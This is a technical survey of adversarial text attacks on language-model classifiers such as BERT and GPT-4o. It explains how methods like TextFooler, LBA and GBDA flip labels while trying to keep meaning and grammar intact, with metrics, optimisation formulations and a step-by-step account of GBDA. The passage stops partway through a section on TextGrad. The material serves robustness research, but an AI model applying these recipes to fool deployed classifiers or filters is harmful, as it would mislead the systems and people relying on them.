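# Balancing attack success against meaning and grammar in adversarial text generation

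## What an adversarial text must achieve, and how each goal is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. In text, the alteration usually replaces a few words or characters. The model under attack, called the victim model, is often a classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as favourable and unfavourable reviews.

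*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a widely used software library of attacks, gives a short example. A classifier built on the language model BERT labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence, though any reader would take both versions as praise. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the program that found this swap, as a simple baseline for later work to beat.

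TextFooler also produces label flips that should not count as successes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from film reviews. In one, TextFooler changed a statement that the film's makers deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to say that they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but negative is arguably the right label for the altered review because its meaning changed. In another, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", which also flipped the label but is ungrammatical.

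An attacker has three goals: cause the error, keep the meaning, and keep the grammar. Here, faithfulness means the second and third together. Jin and colleagues also check that people still give the altered text its original label. This check mostly overlaps with keeping the meaning, but an edit can preserve the meaning and still change the correct label. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

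Attacks differ in how many of these goals they pursue. Some change individual characters and accept misspellings. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, shows two altered versions of a review beginning "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A character-level attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader might take for a typo. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks much stranger although every word is spelled correctly. Whether a reader suspects tampering is a further property, and few automatic measures of it exist.

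### Why text is harder than images

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the general definition. Let $h$ be the victim, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label, with $h(x) = y$. An adversarial example is an $x'$ such that

$$h(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(x, x') \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\rho$ measures how noticeable the change is and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker allows.

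Both halves are manageable for images. Pixels are numbers, so the ordinary distance between two lists of pixel values can serve as $\rho$. The attacker can also compute the gradient (the direction of change that raises the victim's error fastest) and shift every pixel slightly along it. The result can look identical to the original, even side by side.

Words are discrete, so a small step along a gradient generally lands on a point that corresponds to no word. For example, no word lies one per cent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, because inserting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A reader who has both texts will nearly always spot the difference, so the attack must preserve the original meaning in acceptable prose rather than make an invisible change.

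In 2021, the strongest attack on BERT that Guo and colleagues knew of cut a news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, while attacks on image models could routinely reduce accuracy to zero. Guo and colleagues' own gradient-based method cut the news classifier's accuracy to 2.5%.

### Why researchers write such texts

One use of adversarial text is to test models, which can score well on an ordinary test set and still be brittle. The BERT classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked got 86.0% of film reviews right, but only 11.5% once TextFooler had altered them.

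The other use is as training data, in the hope that a model trained on altered texts with their correct labels will learn to ignore the alterations. In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues tried this on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with 3,000 training samples. TextFooler reduced the network's accuracy from 77.3% to 2.2%. After training on TextFooler's output, its accuracy under the same attack was 29.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell to 61.9%. In *Reevaluating*, by contrast, adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training set made no significant difference to robustness and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text.

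Faithfulness is important here because an altered text keeps the original's label. If the "sappy motorbike" review goes into the training set marked positive, the model is trained on a wrong label.

### The measures

Since nobody can read every candidate text during a search, researchers rely on automatic measures, which are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement.

| Measure | Takes in | Returns | Attacker wants |
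| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | the victim's answers on a test set, before and after the attack | a percentage | high |
| Share of words changed | original and altered text | a percentage | low |
| Sentence-encoder cosine similarity | original and altered text | a number from −1 to 1 | high |
| BERTScore | original and altered text | precision, recall and their F1 | high |
| Perplexity | one text, plus a language model to score it | a number from 1 upwards | low |
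| Grammar-checker count | one text, or both for a comparison | a number of errors | low |

**Attack success rate** is the share of inputs the victim classified correctly before the attack but misclassifies after it. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) computes it as successes divided by successes plus failures, skipping inputs that the victim already got wrong. Older papers often report accuracy after the attack instead, but this is easy to convert. If accuracy falls from 86.0% to 11.5%, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%. The term can have a different meaning outside classification. *Led to Mislead* (2026), which studies attacks on search rankings, counts a success whenever the altered document moves up the list.

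**Share of words changed**, or perturbation rate, is the number of positions where the original and adversarial texts differ, divided by the length of the text. Swapping "perfect" for "spotless" in a five-word review gives 20%. Text length matters when comparing results. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words (about three) in film reviews averaging 20 words, and 6.1% (about thirteen) in reviews averaging 215. The measure also counts replacing a word with a synonym the same as replacing it with an antonym.

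**Sentence-encoder similarity** attempts to capture meaning. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual choice comes from Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*: an English string goes in and a vector of 512 numbers comes out. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

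$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. Cer and colleagues preferred to convert the cosine into an angle, as $1 - \arccos(\cos(u,v))/\pi$, which worked better on average. A cosine of 0.90 becomes about 0.86 on that scale, so a threshold from one paper may not carry over to another. On a standard test of sentence pairs, the scores from the larger of their two encoders had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings. That is respectable, but loose enough to let bad pairs through.

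**BERTScore** compares texts token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to judge machine translations and image captions, where counting shared words goes wrong. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", word-matching measures prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on its context, then pairs it with the most similar token in the other text. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the vectors for the original's tokens and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those for the altered text's, all scaled to length one. Then

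$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, $R$, is low when something in the original has no counterpart in the altered text. Precision, $P$, is low when the altered text contains something new. In principle scores run from −1 to 1, but in practice they bunch together, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling, $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67. Anyone reading a BERTScore in an attack paper needs to know which version it is. (Even then, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns, replacing an adjective with its antonym could get past the check.)

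**Perplexity** is the common proxy for fluency. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the definition for a text of $t$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Values are comparable only between texts scored by the same model, and for attack papers that model is still commonly GPT-2, from 2019. Perplexity also involves no comparison with the original, so a fluent sentence about something else entirely can score well.

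**Grammar-checker counts** usually come from LanguageTool, an open-source program that detects errors in a text using thousands of hand-written rules for English. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) separates the errors present in the altered text from those the attack introduced, which is useful because text written online often contains errors already. In *Reevaluating*, LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's output. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples from two attacks, wrong verb forms such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

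### Access to the victim

How well an attack does on these measures depends partly on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Score-only access ("soft-label" in the literature) returns a confidence for each possible answer, while label-only access ("hard-label") returns just the answer. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercial interfaces give no confidence scores, so the label-only setting is the realistic one for many attackers.

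An attacker who can see the victim model's confidence scores can delete one word at a time and measure how far the confidence drops. If the model returns only labels, most deletions change nothing and so reveal little. Label-only attacks therefore tend to replace words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restore as much of the original as they can without losing the flip. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that this wastes queries and damages the text. Their method instead starts from the original and looks for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable.

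The number of queries an attack makes is a further measure, because queries cost money and attract attention. In the *LBA* experiments, an earlier label-only method called LeapAttack fooled BERT on 90.7% of film reviews with 50 queries per review, and changed 23.6% of the words. With 150 queries, its success rate rose only slightly, to 94.6%, but it changed 14.7% of the words, and the GPT-2 perplexity of its texts fell from 325 to 217. Nearly all of the improvement was in faithfulness, which the success rate doesn't measure.

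At the same 50 queries TextFooler, which had access to scores, changed just 11.4% of the words but succeeded on 13.7% of reviews. Neither program beats the other on both counts, which is the kind of situation that the notion of Pareto-optimality describes. (The comparison flatters TextFooler somewhat, since its average covers only the reviews it managed to flip.)

Larger models are vulnerable too. With 50 queries per review, the label-only attacks in the *LBA* study succeeded on 89.6% of film reviews against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against a GPT-4o model, though neither is a current system. LBA, the most faithful of the methods, had to change 19.8% of the words to fool the GPT-4o model, compared with 14.9% for LLaMA 2.

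### The parts of an attack

Most of these programs share a structure, which TextAttack splits into four components. The goal function scores an altered text and determines whether the attack has succeeded. The constraints compare a candidate with the current text and check whether the candidate is allowed. The transformation takes a text and returns a list of possible alterations. The search method selects which alterations to try, and in what order, until one succeeds or the options run out.

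TextFooler's goal function accepts any wrong label. The search ranks words by how much the victim's scores shift when each is deleted, leaving out function words such as "the", and tries them in that order. For each word, the transformation proposes up to 50 near-synonyms from word vectors tuned to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart. The constraints discard candidates that have a different part of speech or lower the sentence-encoder similarity too far. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

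The parts are interchangeable. With a new goal function, the other three parts of TextFooler can attack a translation system. This also makes published success rates hard to compare, because a higher rate may come from a better search or from looser constraints. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of GeneticAttack, an earlier program that breeds candidate texts over many generations. In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints on the same 1,000 film reviews. The genetic search had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%, which showed that TextFooler's earlier lead had come from its looser constraints. However, the genetic search needed about 3,200 queries per review, while TextFooler's needed 77.

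## Writing the conflict as an optimisation problem

A program that searches for adversarial texts needs a numerical score for each goal and a rule for balancing the scores when improving one worsens another. Write $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the altered one. The attack loss $L_{\text{att}}(x')$ falls as the victim model gets closer to giving a wrong answer. The meaning loss $L_{\text{mean}}(x, x')$ could be one minus the similarity score, and the grammar loss $L_{\text{gram}}(x')$ could be the logarithm of the perplexity. Lower is better for all three. Researchers combine these losses in four main ways, which can lead to different choices from the same candidate texts.

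### Hard thresholds

The attacker can set limits on the faithfulness losses and minimise the attack loss within them:

$$\min_{x'} L_{\text{att}}(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{mean}}(x,x') \le \epsilon_{\text{mean}},\;\; L_{\text{gram}}(x') \le \epsilon_{\text{gram}}.$$

If the minimum similarity is 0.8, then $\epsilon_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.2. The constraint rules out a candidate at 0.79, however badly it misleads the victim model, and treats candidates at 0.81 and 0.99 as equally acceptable.

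The objective and the constraint can also be swapped. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two problems for images: finding any error within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and finding the smallest distortion that causes an error. The second is more general but harder, because solving it amounts to solving the first for every $\epsilon$. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) applies the second form to text, minimising perplexity and maximising similarity subject to the victim model being wrong.

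### A weighted sum

Alternatively, the attacker can add the losses together:

$$\min_{x'}\; w_{\text{att}} L_{\text{att}}(x') + w_{\text{mean}} L_{\text{mean}}(x,x') + w_{\text{gram}} L_{\text{gram}}(x').$$

The weights set a rate of exchange between the goals. A recent example comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, who train an attacker model to maximise the reward

$$r = \alpha \cdot (\text{drop in the victim's confidence}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{similarity score}).$$

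With $\alpha = 0.5$, a confidence drop of 0.5 at similarity 0.9 and a drop of 0.8 at similarity 0.6 both score 0.70, so the objective does not favour the more faithful text.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on natural language inference, where a classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It cut the classifier's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. However, the reward is a sum with no term for grammar, so it doesn't penalise ungrammatical edits. In one example, the attack replaces the full stop after "those people" with a "g", giving "those peopleg". Before the edit, BERT correctly predicted with 92% confidence that one sentence followed from the other. Afterwards, it predicted "neutral" with 58% confidence.

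Weights are also hard to set. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, studied related problems, such as making a translation more formal without changing its meaning. They note that finding good weights usually means trying many combinations, which takes a lot of computation. The losses can also have different scales. A negative log-probability can grow without limit, while a similarity score usually lies between 0 and 1, so the smaller loss may have almost no effect on the optimisation. Weights that suit one input may not suit the next. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that, for images, the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models.

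### Penalties that adapt

A third formulation keeps the thresholds but enforces them through penalties:

$$L_{\text{att}} + \lambda_{\text{mean}}(L_{\text{mean}} - \epsilon_{\text{mean}}) + \lambda_{\text{gram}}(L_{\text{gram}} - \epsilon_{\text{gram}}).$$

This looks like a weighted sum, but the program revises the multipliers $\lambda$ as it goes. After each change to the text, it sets

$$\lambda_{\text{mean}} \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{mean}} + \eta\,(L_{\text{mean}} - \epsilon_{\text{mean}})\bigr),$$

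and does the same for grammar. The penalty grows for as long as the text breaks the constraint and shrinks once it complies.

Kumar and colleagues use $\eta = 2$. If the multiplier starts at zero and the meaning loss stays 0.25 over its limit, the multiplier rises by 0.5 per step and reaches 2.0 after four steps. If the loss then settles 0.05 under the limit, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per step and takes twenty steps to return to zero, during which it keeps pushing the text further inside the limit than necessary. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the constraint has no effect, so the text can drift back over the limit and the cycle repeats. To reduce this oscillation, Kumar and colleagues add a damping term that strengthens the penalty during a violation and weakens it afterwards.

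Rony and colleagues use a variant called the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty parameter alongside the multiplier. This parameter grows when a constraint fails to improve. They found that the multiplier tended to spike, so they smoothed it by averaging over steps. On one image of a handwritten digit, this reduced the final distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives each constraint its own multiplier and penalty parameter. For text, that would let the penalty for bad grammar rise without raising the penalty for changed meaning.

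### A vector of losses

The fourth formulation doesn't combine the losses at all:

$$\min_{x'} \bigl(L_{\text{att}}(x'),\; L_{\text{mean}}(x,x'),\; L_{\text{gram}}(x')\bigr).$$

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this in a program called HydraText. Its three objectives are the victim model's error, the number of words replaced and the similarity score.

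Vectors have no natural order from best to worst, so "minimise" needs a new meaning. One text *dominates* another if it is no worse on any loss and better on at least one. A text is Pareto-optimal if no possible text dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal texts together form the Pareto front. (Strictly, the front is the set of their loss values.)

A solution on the Pareto front is not necessarily useful. The unaltered original is normally on the front, because any edit that changes the meaning at all scores worse on similarity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a Pareto solution may still be unacceptable on a critical task. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) points out that there is no clear way to choose among Pareto-optimal solutions without knowing the user's preferences. The attacker still has to choose,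 but can do so after seeing the options.

### A text that no weighted sum selects

Suppose an attacker has three candidate texts, each with an attack score and a faithfulness score, where higher is better. The attack score is the probability that the victim model assigns to the wrong label in a two-label task, so an attack succeeds when this score is above 0.5.

| Text | Attack | Faithfulness | Sum with equal weights | Largest shortfall from 0.95 |
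| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.65 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal within this set. B is arguably the best choice because it fools the victim model, unlike C, and is more faithful than A.

Yet no weighted sum selects it. Give attack the weight $w$ and faithfulness $1-w$. The totals are

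$$A: 0.40 + 0.55w, \qquad B: 0.60, \qquad C: 0.95 - 0.65w.$$

A beats B whenever $w$ is above 0.364, and C beats B whenever $w$ is below 0.538. These ranges overlap, so at least one of A and C beats B at every weight. On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C. B would need a faithfulness of about 0.70, at the same attack score, to reach that line.

Minimising the largest shortfall does select B. The best score on either goal is 0.95, so the attacker takes (0.95, 0.95) as the ideal and measures how far each text falls short. A misses by 0.55 on faithfulness, C by 0.65 on attack, and B by 0.35 on both. This is the Tchebycheff method. In general it solves

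$$\min_{x'} \max_i\; w_i\,\bigl(z_i - s_i(x')\bigr),$$

where $s_i$ is the score on goal $i$, $z_i$ is its ideal value and $w_i$ is a weight. Here B wins for any attack weight between 0.35 and about 0.61, A wins above that range and C below it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the theorem behind this: some choice of weights selects a solution if and only if no other solution is better on every goal at once.

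An attacker can also find B by using a hard threshold. If the attacker requires a faithfulness of at least 0.5 and maximises the attack score, A is excluded and B has a higher attack score than C. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes how repeating this with a range of thresholds can trace the whole front, including the parts that a weighted sum misses.

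Gradient descent is slow with the Tchebycheff method because the maximum switches abruptly from one goal to another. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with the smooth function $\mu \log \sum_i \exp\bigl(w_i(z_i - s_i)/\mu\bigr)$. With two goals and $\mu = 0.05$, this differs from the true maximum by at most 0.035.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the front. Varying the weights can reach all of a front that bulges towards the ideal point. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that a weighted sum finds only the extremes when the front bends inwards, as it does at B. Because neural networks compute the losses in text problems, Kumar and colleagues take the front to bend inwards. That doesn't quite follow, since complicated losses can still produce a front that bulges towards the ideal point. But texts are discrete, so isolated points like B can occur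 whatever the losses look like.

The distinction also matters only if the goals conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software built around AI agents, found that a single design was best on both objectives in the last generation of one experiment, so there was no trade-off to make. In adversarial text, the goals do conflict. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Even so, Lin and colleagues cite several studies of deep multi-task learning in which more elaborate gradient methods did not significantly outperform well-tuned weighted sums, so the theoretical gap may be small in practice.

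### Pareto-stationarity

A program that follows gradients can't check every possible text, so it looks for a condition that it can test where it stands. A point is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the goals' gradients is zero:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla L_i = 0, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

For example, if the attack gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the meaning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make them cancel. Any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. MGDA, an algorithm that searches for steps to lower every loss at once, stops at such points.

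For smooth losses, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary (leaving aside points at the edge of the allowed region), but the reverse is false. Guo and colleagues, for example, use an attack loss that drops to exactly zero once the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. Its gradient is then also zero, so putting all the weight on the attack satisfies the stationarity condition. Every input that fools the victim model by that margin is therefore Pareto-stationary, even if its original meaning has been lost. No step can improve every goal, because the attack loss is already at its minimum, but many steps could improve the meaning without making another goal worse.

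### What the goals share

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) applied these ideas to multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. In one experiment, a network labelled each pixel in street scenes by type of object, separated the individual objects and estimated distances. The tasks shared many of the network's weights, so a change that improved the distance estimates could make the labels less accurate.

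An attack on text can be treated the same way, with each goal as a task. The victim model, the similarity encoder and the language model that computes perplexity all stay fixed. The goals share whatever the attacker can change, which is commonly one of three things.

The program can search over the text itself, trying edits and comparing the results, as R&R and HydraText do. Every candidate is real text, so the scores apply to something a person could read. But there are no gradients with respect to words, so trying edits is the only way to find out how the goals conflict.

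**A continuous relaxation of the text.** Guo and colleagues, in their attack GBDA, and Kumar and colleagues both replace the words with a table of probabilities, with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. For a 20-token text and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the table has 610,440 adjustable numbers. Each goal now has a gradient with respect to the same table, so a program can calculate whether two goals require opposite changes to it. The attacker needs white-box access to the victim or to a model that stands in for it. The program must also turn the table back into words at the end, and the resulting text may do badly on some losses even if the table did well on all of them.

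Some attacks optimise the weights of a model that writes the text. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, fine-tune a paraphrasing model. Chen and colleagues adjust about 0.6 million of the 109.5 million parameters in a BERT-based model. Both methods need the victim model's confidence scores but not its gradients. Training balances the goals on average across a set of examples, so a change to the weights that helps with most reviews may ruin a few. However, the attacker only has to run the optimisation once. Roth and colleagues say their trained model produces an example in a few milliseconds, while a search can take minutes or even hours.

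The analogy with multi-task learning is imperfect. In Sener and Koltun's networks, each task also has some weights of its own, which can reduce the conflict between tasks. The goals of an attack have no separate variables, because every change to the text affects all of them.

An attack goal can also be completed, whereas a distance estimate can always get more accurate. Once the victim model predicts the wrong label, raising its confidence in that label is of little use. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) addresses this issue for images. One of the problems it studies is fooling several models with a single perturbation, so each model is a task and the perturbation is the shared variable. Standard multi-objective optimisation kept working on models it had already fooled. The paper's method shifts the weight to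 the models not yet fooled, and it fooled all the models at once more often.

### Thresholds or trade-offs?

There is a good argument that attacks shouldn't trade away any faithfulness. Morris and colleagues define success in yes-or-no terms, requiring that the victim err and the text satisfy every constraint. On this definition, the review with the "surprisingly sappy motorbike" is not an adversarial example at all, however confident the victim is in the wrong label.

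Roth and colleagues build this view into their training reward,

$$r = \max\bigl(0,\, \min(c,\; \eta\,\delta\,V)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the drop in the victim's confidence, $\eta$ is a scaling factor and $c$ is a cap. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the text meets all the constraints and 0 otherwise. The constraints include a similarity of at least 0.8, a probability of at least 0.5 that the sentence is linguistically acceptable, and a probability below 0.2 that it contradicts the original. A text that fails any of these earns nothing, whereas a weighted sum could still reward it handsomely.

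Choosing the thresholds is difficult, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the constraints. TextFooler's threshold for the similarity of swapped words was 0.5, and GeneticAttack's was 0.75. R&R requires a similarity of 0.95 between whole sentences. *From Insight to Exploit* uses a language model to grade similarity, and accepts a grade of 6 from Llama-3-70B but requires 7 from GPT-4o. The threshold for Llama-3-70B was set at 6 because the model never gave a 3, 4 or 5, which left a convenient gap between low and high grades.

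A threshold also depends on the accuracy of the model that measures similarity. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that when a text passes the similarity check without keeping its meaning, the flaw lies in the similarity model, regardless of how the victim model classifies the text. Roth and colleagues had to add to their constraints by trial and error. They limited changes in length to rule out very short outputs, and they banned opening or closing a sentence with words such as "however", because these words softened the text enough to sway the classifier.

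Morris and colleagues partly answer this by calibrating thresholds against human judgments. They asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. The stricter thresholds came from this kind of survey, so they are less arbitrary than a round number, but they still depend on the choice of 4.

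Another objection is that TextFooler applies its constraints at every step of the search, which can stop it from reaching a good text by way of a bad one. Changing "the film is" to "the films are" one word at a time means going through "the films is", which a grammar check would reject. Requiring each edit to make immediate progress against the victim causes a similar problem. Xu and colleagues observe that some edits do nothing alone but fool the victim in combination, so R&R sometimes accepts a change that lowers its overall score. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier label-only attack for searching only among texts that already fool the victim. HydraText drops that restriction and does better on both success and faithfulness, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

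The two arguments are compatible, because one is about what counts as a success and the other is about how to search for one. Xu and colleagues trade the goals off during the search, then count only texts with a similarity above 0.95 as successes. Kumar and colleagues found that sentences that read badly could quickly satisfy fixed constraints, so they start with loose limits and tighten them between steps 40 and 80 of a 100-step run.

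An attacker can avoid choosing a single final threshold by reporting results at several. *TransFool* (2023), an attack on translation systems, plots its success rate against the minimum similarity required and against the maximum number of added grammar errors allowed. The success rate falls as either limit tightens, and a reader who finds one threshold too lax can look up the rate at a stricter one.

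## Adding the losses together and following the gradient

A language model doesn't operate on words directly. Its first layer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors to the rest of the network. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so the only obstacle to gradient descent is the choice of token itself. A continuous relaxation gets round this by giving the model a blend of embeddings. If a position has probability 0.7 of being "worry" and 0.3 of being "hell", the model receives

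$$0.7\,e(\text{worry}) + 0.3\,e(\text{hell}),$$

which is the embedding of no word, but the network can process it like any other vector. Raising the probability of "hell" slightly moves the vector slightly, so each loss has a gradient with respect to the probabilities. The attacker can add the losses with fixed weights and follow the gradient of the sum, but the program must still turn the blends back into words at the end.

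### GBDA, step by step

Guo and colleagues introduced GBDA ("gradient-based distributional attack") in 2021, and later attacks borrow heavily from it. GBDA computes its table of token probabilities from a matrix $\Theta$ of adjustable scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. In each row, every score starts at zero except the original token's, which starts at 12 or 15. With BERT's 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 0.84 or 0.99, so the search begins close to the unaltered text.

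If the victim model only ever saw blends, the program might settle on a blend that fools it although no single word would. GBDA therefore adds random noise $g$, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, and divides by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\bigr)}{\sum_v \exp\bigl((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\bigr)}.$$

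Suppose "worry" has a score of 2 and "hell" a score of 1, and the noise raises them to 2.3 and 1.9. At $T=1$ the sample is a 60/40 blend, but at $T=0.1$ it is 98% "worry". As $T$ approaches zero, each sample becomes a single token, and each token appears with its softmax probability. Samples at a low temperature are therefore almost like real text and still have gradients.

GBDA computes three losses on these samples. The attack loss is

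$$\ell = \max\bigl(\phi_y - \max_{k \ne y}\phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $\phi_k$ is the victim's raw score for label $k$, $y$ is the correct label and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the wrong label should lead. If the scores are 4 for the correct label and 1 for the best wrong one, and $\kappa$ is 5, the loss is 8. The fluency loss is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model (the logarithm of the perplexity, multiplied by the number of tokens), with an average over tokens wherever the input is a blend. The meaning loss is one minus the BERTScore recall, $R$, with rarer words counting for more. The full objective is

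$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R)\bigr].$$

Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and used held-out data to choose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200. Each of the 100 optimisation steps draws ten noisy samples, averages their losses and updates the matrix. The program then draws up to 100 texts made of real tokens from the final probabilities, stopping at the first that fools the victim.

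In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues reported that GBDA cut the news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, with a similarity score of 0.82. The conference version, published later that year, has slightly weaker results, with accuracy falling from 95.1% to 3.5% and a similarity of 0.80. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose substitutes, left the classifier at 10.6% accuracy with a similarity of 0.63. GBDA did better on both measures, but it had access to the classifier's weights, whereas BERT-Attack had only the classifier's scores.

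A second experiment removed that advantage. Guo and colleagues optimised the matrix against a classifier built on GPT-2, then tried samples on the BERT classifier, seeing only its labels. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8%, with a similarity of 0.69 and an average of 107 queries, about half as many as BERT-Attack needed. BAE, another attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model, had a higher similarity of 0.75 but left accuracy at 13.0%. The weight $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ controlled the same trade-off in GBDA. Raising it from 10 to 50 made the edits milder, but the attacker then needed more queries to reach a given accuracy.

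The fluency loss clearly affects the output. One news story reports that the European Commission will approve "accession talks with Turkey". Without the fluency loss, GBDA produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, GBDA produced "eurozone Union" and "accession talks with Barcelona". The second version reads like news, but it falsely reports that Barcelona is in talks to join the European Union. In another story, "personal computers" became "personal consumers". Swapping one noun in a forty-token text lowers BERTScore only slightly, so a fluent but false text can have a low total loss.

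Returning to real words disturbs the balance further. Guo and colleagues note that some samples fail to fool the victim even after the optimisation has succeeded, because the loss was only an approximation computed on blends. GBDA then draws again and accepts any sample that flips the label, even one with an unlikely, clumsy token, so this last selection ignores the weights the attacker chose for meaning and fluency. Guo and colleagues point out that a filter would be easy to add at this stage, but they did not add one. The victim may also split the text into different tokens from the ones GBDA optimised. For example, GBDA may choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", but the victim's tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack.

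Starting close to the original has a drawback too, because it makes the gradients small. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which computes gradients through a similar relaxation, notes that the softmax output barely changes with its inputs when one token has nearly all the probability. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.13 at GBDA's gentler starting point and 0.009 at the stricter one. GBDA's optimiser, Adam, partly compensates by rescaling small gradients.

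### TextGrad and T-PGD

GBDA lets any token become any other. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) separates the decision of where to edit from that of what to write. A variable $z_i$ between 0 and 1 gives the probability of changing position $i$, and $u_{ij}$ gives the probability of using candidate $j$ there. The candidates come from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences. The sum of the $z_i$ can be at most a quarter of the number of words in the text.

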